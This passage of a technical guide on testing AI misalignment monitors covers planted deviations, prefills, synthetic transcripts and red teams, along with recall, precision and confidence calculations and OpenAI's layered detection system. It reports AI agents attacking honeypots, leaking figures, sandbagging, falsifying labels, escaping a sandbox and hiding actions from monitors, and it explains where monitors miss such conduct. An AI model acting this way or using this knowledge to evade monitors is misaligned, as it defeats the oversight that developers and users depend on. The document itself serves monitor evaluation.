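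Deviations planted in code can be confirmed more firmly, by running tests. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test called SilentSwap from ordinary software projects with detailed documentation. In one illustration, the documentation calls for a program to accept an answer only if it matches the correct one exactly, but the altered code accepts any answer with a similar meaning. A model made each change and wrote a new test that the original code passed and the altered code failed. The project's existing tests had to pass both before and after the change. Each project received five changes, and the researchers checked that each one still had its effect when the other four were present. Human reviewers then checked the written explanations of the changes and reached agreement on 468 of 500.

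Evaluators could use the same procedure for a patch on Elm. They would alter the patch so that it leaves the flaw unfixed but still passes the customer's tests, and write a separate test to prove that the flaw is still there.

An edited run is unrealistic in that everything around the edit comes from an agent that was doing its job. The monitor therefore has no planning, exploration or earlier failed attempts to notice, which can make the deviation unfairly hard to catch. A careless edit makes the deviation unfairly easy to catch if it leaves a contradiction.

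### Continuing a prewritten run

Evaluators can combine editing with a live agent. They write the first part of a run, in which the agent has already begun to deviate, and ask a model to continue as though it had written that part itself. The inserted text, called a prefill, lets evaluators study rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur, but the model may recognise that it did not write the text or decline to continue the deviation.

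Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often models recognise that text attributed to them was inserted. They started with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that favoured the other answer. When asked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With the most revealing form of questioning, it identified 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

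Models also returned to their usual answer without saying that anything was wrong. Opus 4.5 did not follow the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model identified the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether it changed course. A model may therefore refuse to continue a planted deviation even when evaluators imitate its style.

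In a setting closer to a monitor test, the researchers gave models runs that already contained seriously misaligned actions. When asked, Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of these actions. The researchers had no comparable runs that the model had produced itself, so some of the denials may reflect a tendency to deny bad behaviour. In a separate test, models that only had to continue a conversation almost never remarked on replaced text. Only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted.

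When evaluators plant deviations, the more common problem is probably that the live model quietly changes course. Suppose the prewritten part shows the agent logging in to Ash, and the live model then logs out and tells the tester. A monitor should flag the run because it contains a deviation, but the evaluators wrote that deviation and the model corrected it. The evaluators should label the two parts separately and not present the run as an example of a model that persisted in deviating.

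### Wholly synthetic transcripts

A language model can also write an entire run, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the replies from imaginary servers. This costs much less than running agents on real machines, and it can cover situations too dangerous or expensive to stage.

The weakness is realism, which Storf and colleagues tried to improve with a method called STRIDE. They begin with a scenario that specifies the setting, the user's task and, for half of the final set, a deviation. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the full transcript. A second, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the transcript came from a real agent or from a model imitating one, and lists its evidence. If the realism score is below 7 out of 10, the first model uses the criticism to write a new version. Most transcripts pass within three or four rounds, and the process stops after fifteen.

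At first, the discriminator in this loop sometimes flagged the deviation itself as unrealistic, and the writing model removed it. Without a later check, such a transcript would have entered the dataset as a deviation even though it no longer contained one. The researchers fixed this by telling both models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging realism.

After a transcript passes, the writing model has to identify the messages that contain the deviation. A checking model then verifies this evidence against the transcript. The researchers tell the checker what the deviation should be. Otherwise, the checker might overlook the same deviations as the monitor and discard those cases.

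STRIDE produced 1,000 transcripts for the study, across 77 settings and 73 types of misaligned objective. The researchers removed transcripts with content related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because it could make the monitor models refuse to respond. That was reasonable for a general test, but a test of permitted biology work would need both clean and deviant cases with such content.

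### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people who try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Its members read the terms of a task, then create deviations by steering an agent, writing commands themselves or altering the agent's work. They record each deviation as they make it, and someone else can compare their notes with the server logs.

People who write deviations can use knowledge of the work that a model may lack, but they are expensive, so their sets tend to be small. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes sabotage that a red team planted in machine-learning research code. For four of the best examples, each auditor's top five suggestions included the correct repair less than 20% of the time. Developers also hire outsiders to test their monitors. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported on a pilot campaign against auto mode, the Anthropic system that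 decides whether the company's coding agent may take its next action.

A red team's results can mislead if the team keeps only its successes. Suppose the team makes 200 attempts and the monitor catches 180. If the team submits only the other 20 as a test set, the monitor's recall on that set will be zero. Those 20 cases may be the most useful for improving the monitor, but evaluators need to report all 200 attempts to describe its performance fairly. Even then, the recall figure covers only deviations that people devised to beat the monitor, and a model acting on its own may choose different ones.

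### Removing the private instruction

If the private message stays in the transcript, a monitor can catch the deviation by reading the message. For example, it could flag the extra file on Elm just by finding the order to create it. Recall would approach 100% but would barely measure how well the monitor compares actions with the terms. METR therefore removed the side-task instruction before its monitors saw the run, as did Storf and colleagues.

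Cutting the message that assigns the secret task isn't always enough, because the agent may acknowledge it in a reply or repeat it in its chain of thought, as many of METR's agents did. An agent that deviated spontaneously might write out a plan, but it would not mention having been given a secret task. Such remarks could account for part of the 28-point gain in METR's GPT-5 results.

Evaluators can search the chain of thought for references to the instruction and report recall separately for runs that contain them. This is better than deleting the chain of thought, because then they would no longer be testing a full-context monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 38 of 40 runs in which the agent mentions its secret task and 30 of 60 in which it does not. Its overall recall is 68%, but its 50% recall on the second group is the better guide to cases with no instruction to mention.

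### Confirming that the deviation happened

An agent assigned a side task may not do it. In METR's prototype, GPT-5 failed its side task in 9% of runs, and OpenAI's o3-pro often refused certain side tasks. Anthropic found that some agents in SHADE-Arena claimed to have attempted a side task when they had not. Evaluators therefore need evidence from the system itself that the side task was done, such as the extra file on Elm.

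Storf and colleagues encountered the problem on a larger scale when they tested their monitors on ControlArena, a collection of environments in which live agents run real code. About 49% of the agents with a side task did not complete it, and the researchers excluded those runs. Including them could greatly lower the measured recall. Suppose 51 of 100 agents complete their side task and the other 49 ignore it. If a monitor flags 41 of the 51 and none of the rest, its true recall is about 80%, but evaluators who label all 100 runs as deviations will report 41%.

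Leaving out every failure will also discard some real deviations, because a blocked attempt still counts as one. Storf and colleagues could not reliably distinguish agents that tried and failed from those that ignored the instruction. Where server logs show the attempts, evaluators can keep them as a separate group. Otherwise, the test set will contain mostly side tasks that were easy to complete.

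### Looking for leftover cues

Even a real deviation may carry traces of how evaluators produced it. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, inserted formatting tags when it reloaded messages from GPT-5.2. The tags were visible only in the raw data. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue to who had written the text, and removing them substantially changed the results. If tags like these appeared only in planted runs, a monitor could have perfect recall just by looking for them.

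Synthetic transcripts can also repeat phrases from the instructions given to the model that wrote them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a filter that rejects such transcripts. The researchers adjusted it until it flagged none of 500 real responses. They also rejected near-copies, which they identified by the share of eight-word sequences that a transcript had in common with any other. A separate judge agreed with the intended labels on 1,284 of the 1,287 transcripts they accepted.

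Filters find only the cues that somebody thought to look for. A more general check is to remove the deviation from a copy of each planted transcript and run the monitor again. Suppose the monitor flags 45 of 50 planted transcripts, and still flags 30 of those 45 without the deviation. Then only 15 flags depended on the deviation. Something else in the transcript, such as an odd file name or a suspiciously tidy server reply, triggered the other 30.

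### Matching each plant with a clean run

To keep a monitor from separating planted and clean runs by length or subject, evaluators can give the same agent the same main task without the deviation. METR did so when it ran its main tasks with no side task attached. The plants on Elm and Oak would have these partners:

| Plant | Evidence that it worked | Clean partner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra payload: the proof code also leaves a file on Elm. | The file is on Elm after the run. | The agent writes proof code for the same flaw, with no private message. |
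| Scope violation: the agent logs in to Ash. | Ash's own log records the login. | The agent does the same task with Ash in reach and never contacts it. |
| Sabotage: the report omits a flaw on Oak. | The flaw is in the scan results and missing from the report. | The original run, before the edit. |
| Underperformance: a trained copy stops its search of Oak early. | The copy finds the flaw far less often than the original model. | The original model searches Oak thoroughly. |

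A clean partner keeps the request but lacks the deviation, while the swap test keeps the action and changes the request. The two checks reveal different faults, since a monitor might be good at detecting extra files but unable to distinguish those the customer requested from those the customer did not.

Someone still has to inspect the clean partners, because Redwood Research found that real research code contains bugs and questionable design choices that look like sabotage, which made its auditors miscalibrated. Storf and colleagues deliberately used this difficulty in Gloom, a second synthetic method in which one model plays the agent and another plays the computer. They could instruct some of the well-behaved agents to be clumsy or make accidental errors, so a monitor had to distinguish incompetence from scheming.

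### Holding back attack policies

Developers often improve a monitor by studying the planted deviations it misses. Evaluators should therefore reserve whole attack policies for the final test, because new transcripts from a policy used in development may repeat the same incidental clues. If every extra payload leaves a file with a similar name, for example, the monitor may learn to recognise the name without getting better at finding payloads. Evaluators might develop the monitor with private instructions and edited transcripts, then test it on deviations produced by a trained model and a human red team.

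Storf and colleagues developed their monitors on synthetic transcripts from STRIDE and Gloom, then tested them on 7,500 ControlArena runs. They scored the monitors on recall at false positive rates up to 20%, where a perfect monitor gets 1.0 and guessing gets 0.1. The best combination from 15 prompts and three models scored 0.866 on the test runs when chosen using STRIDE and 0.853 when chosen using Gloom. So synthetic transcripts can be useful for choosing a monitor for live agents.

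Further tuning mostly failed to raise the test score and sometimes lowered it. Only human revisions to a prompt developed on STRIDE produced a gain, which was modest. The researchers found signs in the tuned prompts that tuning had fitted them to quirks of the synthetic data. But unfamiliar data is probably not the only limit, because a monitor they developed on 1,000 separate ControlArena runs scored 0.81, no better than those developed on synthetic runs.

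The test runs also relied on private side tasks, so they do not cover spontaneous deviations. A held-back attack policy is a fresh test only until developers use its results to adjust the monitor, after which the next test needs a new policy. Publishing the cases can have a similar effect, because later models may train on them. Anthropic kept most of SHADE-Arena private for this reason.

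## Measuring recall, precision and uncertainty

A finished test leaves evaluators with four counts. Suppose they give a monitor 200 runs with planted deviations and 2,000 clean runs, and get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted deviation | 184 true positives | 16 false negatives | 200 |
| Clean case | 20 false positives | 1,980 true negatives | 2,000 |

The main measures are ratios of these counts:

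- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 184 ÷ 200 = 92%
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) = 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 184 ÷ 204 = 90%

Some papers call recall the true positive rate or sensitivity. The true negative rate, or specificity, is the share of clean runs that the monitor does not flag, here 99%. The miss rate is the share of deviations that it fails to flag, here 8%.

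### Confidence intervals

If the evaluators repeated the test with 200 new runs from the same attack policies, the monitor would probably not flag exactly 184 of them. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the result, built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval suits monitor tests because it still works when a share is close to 0% or 100%. For an observed share p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the formulas are:

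Centre = (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 200, the centre is 0.912 and the half-width is 0.038, so the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. The monitor might be missing anywhere from one deviation in twenty to one in eight. Catching 23 deviations in 25 runs also gives a recall of 92%, but the interval runs from 75% to 98%. For the false positive rate, 20 flags in 2,000 clean runs give an interval from about 0.65% to 1.5%.

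One monitor can be better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap. If both read the same 200 planted runs, evaluators should compare them on the runs where they disagree. Suppose monitor A catches 184 and monitor B catches 176. If A caught everything that B caught plus 8 more, all 8 disagreements favour A, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the monitors were equally good. But if A alone caught 20 runs and B alone caught 12, equally good monitors would show a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

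These calculations account only for random variation in which runs were included in the test. If all 200 planted deviations were extra payloads, the interval would be no wider, even though the test would provide little evidence of how well the monitor detects sabotage.

### Precision in real use

The 90% precision applies only to the test set, where 1 run in 11 contains a planted deviation. To predict precision in real use, evaluators need the base rate b, as well as the recall r and the false positive rate f:

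Precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million runs contain 100 deviations. The monitor flags 92 of them, along with 1% of the 999,900 clean runs, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 92 ÷ 10,091, or about 0.9%. Precision is lower than in the test because there are far more clean runs for each deviation, while the monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same.

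| Base rate | True flags per million runs | False flags per million runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11 (the test set) | 83,636 | 9,091 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,200 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 920 | 9,990 | 8.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If each flag took five minutes to check, a person would need about 840 hours to review the flags in the last row and find 92 deviations. Snowflake's reviewers had a similar problem, confirming only 3.4% of the sessions its detector had flagged.

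At that base rate, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 for half its flags to be right. The test's 2,000 clean runs are too few to show whether it meets that standard. Evaluators would need more than 32,000 clean runs without a false alarm.

Some monitors already have a much lower false positive rate than the one in the example. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks, the rate at severity 3 or above would be about 0.06% even if every flag at that level were wrong. The monitor's recall is unknown, however.

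### Thresholds

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score, and evaluators decide how high the score must be to count as a flag. If they lower the threshold, the monitor catches more deviations and raises more false alarms. The monitor in the example might behave like this:

| Flag runs scoring at least | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
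| 0.9 | 60% | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 20% | 0.05% |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve for a monitor that guesses at random follows the diagonal, where recall equals the false positive rate. A better monitor's curve rises steeply at the left edge, because the monitor catches many deviations while raising few false alarms.

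Evaluators often report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is one point on the curve. This allows a fair comparison between a monitor that often assigns high scores and one that rarely does. The fixed rate should be based on how many false alarms staff can investigate. If a company has 10,000 runs a day and can investigate ten false alarms a day, the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%, and the relevant recall in the table is 60%. Averaging recall over the whole curve would include results at thresholds that the company could never use.

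The threshold is an estimate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, only two of the 2,000 clean runs lie above it, so one unusual run could change it substantially. Evaluators should set the threshold on one group of clean runs and measure the false positive rate on another. If they use the same group for both, the measured rate will match the rate they chose even if the monitor produces more false positives on new runs.

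### When a monitor misses nothing

A monitor that catches all of 60 planted deviations has a measured recall of 100%, but its true miss rate could still be close to 5%. If the miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is 4.9%.

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If something has not happened in n independent trials, its rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Evaluators therefore need about 300 planted deviations without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%. (The Wilson interval for 60 catches in 60 has an upper limit of 6% on the miss rate. It is more cautious because it also allows for error in the other direction.)

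Estimates of how often a model deviates need the same caution. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs of the same task. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Counting by action, run or user

The choice between counting actions and counting runs affects the false alarm rate as well as recall. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. In a clean run of 200 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%, if the errors are independent. The monitor could therefore interrupt almost a fifth of a customer's clean runs of this length.

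Counting by user raises the false positive rate further. With a false positive rate of 1% per run, a user with 100 clean runs has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Recall also rises, because the monitor has several chances. If an agent deviates in three of a user's runs and the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each one, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. That may be enough to prompt an investigation of the account, but it doesn't help with damage already done in an unflagged run.

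A company that wants to know how often the monitor will interrupt its customers needs the number of false alarms per user or per working day. Someone deciding whether the monitor can stop a harmful command needs recall per action. A report that gives results in only one unit should at least include the average number of actions per run and runs per user, so that readers can roughly convert between units.

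### Conditioning on successful deviations

Evaluators often calculate recall only for runs in which the deviation succeeded. OpenAI did this when it instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and measured how many of the successful attacks its monitors caught. This leaves out failed attacks, which may be easier to catch because the agent tries many commands, or harder because it gives up early.

Evaluators should report both recall among successful deviations and the rate of successful evasion, which is the share of all runs in which the agent completes its side task without being flagged. The evasion rate can be low because the agent is bad at its side task, even if the monitor misses most successful deviations. Suppose a capable agent completes its side task in 50 of 100 runs and the monitor flags 40 of those. Recall is 80% and the evasion rate is 10%. If a weaker agent completes its side task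 in only 5 of 100 runs and the monitor flags one of those, recall falls to 20%, but the evasion rate also falls, to 4%.

A model can also appear to sandbag by chance. To measure how well monitors detect sandbagging, OpenAI used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly under normal conditions and wrongly when told to underperform. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time would meet this definition in 9% of comparisons even if the model ignored the instruction. The transcript would then contain no evidence of sandbagging, so these cases lower measured recall.

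*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this problem. The researchers compare runs with and without an intervention, such as a hint added to a question, and calculate the smallest share of successful runs that the intervention could have caused. They divide the monitor's flag rate among successful runs by that share and cap the result at 1.

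If a model succeeds in 30% of runs without a hint and 80% with one, the hint must have caused at least 50 of every 80 successes in the hinted runs, or 62.5%. If the monitor attributes half of those successes to the hint, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8. Dividing by 0.625 is a reasonable correction, but the formula ignores flags on runs without the hint. The score should be reported with a false positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score.

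### Urgent pages and delays

A flag may alert someone immediately or wait in a queue for days. OpenAI's production system assigns a priority to each issue it detects and pages the security team only for the highest, P0. Astra sometimes avoided a P0 page in sabotage tests, so evaluators cannot treat every flag as an urgent warning.

Suppose the monitor in the main example flags 184 of the 200 planted runs but sends a page for only 90. Its recall is 92% for flags and 45% for pages. Pages may also have a much lower false positive rate, so each level of alarm needs its own recall and false positive rate. Combining the recall for flags with the false positive rate for pages would be misleading.

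Because a late flag cannot prevent a deviation, evaluators can also report recall by deadline:

| Deadline | Planted runs flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deviation is complete | 70 of 200 | 35% |
| Within 15 minutes | 130 of 200 | 65% |
| Within a day | 184 of 200 | 92% |

The delay before human review should be measured from the deviation. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority security alerts at OpenAI typically reach staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert, but that figure excludes the time between the deviation and the alert. In a real incident in September 2026, the monitor took up to 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, for a total delay of up to 18 minutes.

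A test that uses only short runs may understate detection delays. In some of OpenAI's internal work, the monitor checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space. An agent that deviates early in a long turn could therefore work for a long time before the next check. OpenAI is moving towards checking this work at least every 30 minutes.

### Runs from the same task

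The Wilson interval assumes that runs are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption by running the same task several times. If an agent hides a payload in a similar way each time, a monitor that misses it once will probably miss it again, so ten runs of one task provide less information than ten separate tasks.

Suppose the 200 planted runs consist of 20 tasks with 10 runs each. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between results from the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval for 92% recall then widens from 87–95% to about 79–97%.

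OpenAI's sandbagging tests used 400 questions and 50 software tasks, with three samples of each, and the charts show Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval that treats all the samples as independent is too narrow if answers to the same question resemble one another. With three samples each, the correct interval could be up to about 1.7 times as wide.

Evaluators can calculate a better interval by drawing whole tasks at random from their results, with repeats allowed, then recalculating recall, and doing this thousands of times. The spread of the recall values shows how much the result depends on which tasks they chose. When planning a test, they will usually learn more by adding tasks than by rerunning existing ones. The result can also depend on the attack policy, because 100 tasks from a single policy may share a weakness that another policy would not have.

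### G-mean²

Guan and colleagues (2025) created a set of tests, since adopted by OpenAI and other developers, for monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did or why. They summarise many of the results with a single number called g-mean². For tests that ask whether the model's output has a certain property, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) defines g-mean as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. Squaring it removes the square root:

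G-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The monitor in the main example has a g-mean² of 0.92 × 0.99, or 0.91. Flipping a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero, and one that flags nothing also scores zero because its recall is zero. This makes g-mean² harder to game than recall alone.

But G-mean² treats both kinds of error alike, which makes it a poor measure when deviations are rare. A monitor with a recall of 95.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5% also scores 0.91. In a million runs with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would catch only three or four more deviations than the other monitor, but raise about 45,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. G-mean² is useful for comparing how much evidence different models leave in their transcripts, but a company choosing a monitor needs the recall and false positive rate separately.

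Some tests add an intervention, such as a hint, and measure whether the monitor can tell that it affected the model's answer. These tests make sense only if the hint did affect the answer, so evaluators have to filter out questions where it had no effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes taking 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it, then using a two-stage process to filter the questions and estimate the score. It explains that reusing the filtering responses for scoring would favour effects that chance had exaggerated.

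For example, suppose a hint has no effect on a question, and the model chooses the hinted answer half the time with or without it. Chance alone will make the hint appear to add 10 percentage points or more in about a quarter of such comparisons, and a filter could easily keep those questions. Scoring the monitor on the same responses would then penalise it for failing to detect an influence that never existed. In fresh responses, the apparent effect would usually disappear.

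OpenAI takes a similar precaution in its September 2026 system card for Astra. It also treats a result as unreliable, and does not report it, if a test of an output property has fewer than three positive cases or if fewer than 10% of the cases in an intervention test show a detectable effect.

A monitor that catches three deviations out of three has a 95% Wilson interval from 44% to 100%, so three cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. Small numbers also affected OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol. In a test of whether a model asks for confirmation before certain actions, a monitor that saw only actions scored higher on Astra than on Sol, mostly because it had missed two of Sol's cases. OpenAI concluded that the difference did not appear to be a meaningful improvement.

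### Scores that depend on the agent

A monitor's recall depends partly on how well the agent hides what it does. OpenAI found an example in its ShadeArena test, which gives agents a secret side task. In one task, Astra and Sol both leaked the same confidential figures in a document. When both models used high reasoning effort, a monitor that saw only the agents' actions, not their reasoning, caught Astra more often because Astra usually hid the figures in more conspicuous places. OpenAI notes that Astra was not trying any less hard to conceal them.

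Astra was worse at hiding, but the scores alone could suggest that it was more transparent or that the monitor had improved. A later model that was equally willing to leak the figures but better at hiding it could lower recall again without any change to the monitor. Evaluators comparing two monitors should therefore give both the same transcripts. When they compare two agents, they should read a sample of the catches and misses to find out why the scores differ.

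The false positive rate also depends on the agent. In OpenAI's test of coding tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, Sol's score was lower because some of its clean runs looked suspicious, for example because they contained temporary hacks that it later removed. In the confirmation test, a manual review of the trajectories found that most misses came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader, such as whether a file operation had needed approval. The grader supplies the labels, so a grading error can look like a miss by the monitor.

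Comparisons also depend on what evaluators hold constant. Astra usually writes a shorter chain of thought than Sol at the same reasoning setting, so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought has less text to judge from. OpenAI found that much of the gap between the models closed when it compared chains of thought of similar length. A company that plans to run Astra at a medium setting still needs the result for that setting, because its monitor will read the chains of thought Astra writes at that setting.

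### OpenAI's layered monitor

One way to cope with a low base rate is to pass suspicious runs through several checks, with the expensive ones last. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an internal system of this kind, with layers numbered 0 to 3. NDTV Profit gives an account of how they work:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers read patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts extra false alarms. |
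| 1: model-based reviewer | An AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. |
| 2: investigative agent | An AI agent reconstructs what happened. It can read earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs, system data and past incidents. |

At layer 2, a security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, the security investigator decides after layer 3 whether to alert a person. For other work, it can decide after layer 2. Some critical alerts pause the agent's work automatically.

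Suppose the probes flag 20% of clean runs, the reviewer flags 5% of those, and the investigator flags 1% of the clean runs the reviewer passes on to it. The combined false positive rate is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the same layers catch 98%, 96% and 98% of the deviations that reach them, the combined recall is about 92%. If 1 run in 10,000 contains a deviation, a million runs would produce about 92 correct alerts and 100 false ones, for a precision of 48% instead of 0.9%.

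Evaluators have to measure each of those rates on runs that passed through the earlier layers. A clean run that the probes flag probably looks more suspicious than average, so the reviewer will wrongly flag such runs more often than clean runs in general. Multiplying rates measured separately on ordinary runs would make the system look better than it is.

Deviations can also go undetected because no monitor is running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for independent tests of developers' monitors, distinguishes the claim that monitors are present in every internal setting from the claim that they would detect a rogue agent. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the Hugging Face incident began during internal cyber evaluations in which OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active. If a monitor with 92% recall covers only 80% of runs,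 and deviations are spread evenly across runs, it catches about 74% of all deviations.

### Estimating misses in real traffic

OpenAI sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, to look for deviations they missed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Random samples like this can help estimate recall in real use.

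Suppose a monitor reads a million runs, and reviewers confirm 92 of its flags as deviations. They then read a random 5% of the unflagged runs, almost 50,000 transcripts, and find no deviation. Each missed deviation had a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of leaving out all M misses would be 0.95 to the power of M. That chance falls to 5% at about 58 misses. The rule of three gives a similar answer, 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60.

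So the monitor may have missed as many as 60 deviations, even though the reviewers read almost 50,000 transcripts and found none. The evidence shows only that its recall exceeds about 92 ÷ (92 + 60), or roughly 60%. If the reviewers had found two misses, the best estimate of the total would be 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40, and estimated recall would be about 70%. The upper limit would rise to about 126 misses, which would show only that recall exceeds 42%.

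This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every deviation they read. If they recognise only half, each deviation the monitor missed has a 2.5% chance of being found through the sample, instead of 5%. The monitor may then have missed up to 120 deviations, and the demonstrated recall falls to about 43%. Evaluators can check the reviewers by mixing some planted deviations into the sample, as long as the reviewers cannot tell which ones were planted.

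The evaluators can tighten the estimate by sampling a larger share of transcripts or by sampling over a longer period. With a 20% sample and no misses found, the limit falls to 15 misses and recall must exceed about 86%, but the reviewers would have to read almost 200,000 transcripts. If the evaluators instead kept sampling 5%, collected 920 confirmed catches from ten million runs, and still found no misses in the sample, the limit would remain 60 misses and recall would have to exceed about 94%.

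The second method works only if the monitor, the model and the kind of work stay much the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation and that changes in users, tasks and settings make comparisons harder. Developers who release a new flagship model every few months may have to start again before they have enough data.

Reviewers could also concentrate on unflagged runs that scored just below the threshold. They would probably find more misses for the same effort, and each one could help improve the monitor. But a targeted search doesn't give an upper bound on the number of misses among low-scoring runs, where a well-hidden deviation would be. Evaluators still need a random sample of those runs to estimate recall.

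OpenAI's 5% sample is less informative than the one in the example, because an AI model reviews it first. If the probes and the reviewer miss the same kinds of deviation, the sample won't reveal them. The sample also tests only the probes, so it leaves out deviations that the probes flag and the reviewer wrongly dismisses. It excludes OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic, which NDTV Profit reports go straight to layer 1. To estimate the recall of the whole system, OpenAI would need a random sample of everything that ended without an alert. It does audit current internal traffic and test the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

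For vetted customers, even the number of confirmed catches may be hard to obtain. The version of the system that OpenAI uses for some external customers does not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers, so customers would have to check the flags themselves and share the results. At a base rate of one deviation per 10,000 runs, a customer with 10,000 runs a year would expect only one deviation a year, too few to estimate a monitor's recall. It would have to combine its data with other customers' data or rely on planted deviations.

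## What monitors caught in cyber tasks

The ExploitGym Honeypot, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, is the closest published test to a vetted tester's situation. Its permitted task is offensive security, so a monitor cannot succeed just by noticing that an agent is writing exploits. OpenAI has used the test to measure how often models attack forbidden targets on their own and how many attacks its monitors catch.

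### Spontaneous attacks on the honeypot

ExploitGym is an academic benchmark with 869 challenges. In each, an agent receives a known software flaw and has to write a working exploit, run it against a remote target and retrieve a flag. For the honeypot test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest challenges, including ones the agent may be unable to solve, and planted a second flag in the equipment around the test. The honeypots were an imitation software registry and a storage system. Breaking into them takes about as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym challenges, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

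At maximum reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model think longest, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned challenge in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol vary. An announcement by OpenAI two days before the system card gives 56%, while the product page from OpenAI gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Later that month, OpenAI ran a slightly updated version on more models and counted attempts and successes separately:

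| Model | Attempted an attack | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

About half of GPT-5.6 Luna's attacks failed, compared with a ninth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Recall measured only on successful attacks would therefore leave out about half of Luna's deviations.

Astra's zero on the honeypots is encouraging but narrow. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to resemble the honeypot, although its training penalises unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also cautions that two planted services in unusually hard challenges provide limited evidence about other work. Even within these runs, an agent can deviate in ways the honeypots' logs would not show. For example, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about doing so in 43% of a sample.

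A result of zero also depends on accurate labels. When OpenAI gave Astra a simulated time budget of four hours, the grading flagged one attack, but a manual review found it was a false positive. Without that review, OpenAI would have reported a small attack rate instead of zero.

### Recall on instructed attacks

Because Astra rarely attacks a honeypot on its own, OpenAI told it to break into the storage system and take the flag. OpenAI then calculated recall, the share of successful attacks that a monitor caught, at four levels of reasoning effort. The reasoning-only monitor saw the inputs and the chain of thought, but not the commands, their results or the outputs.

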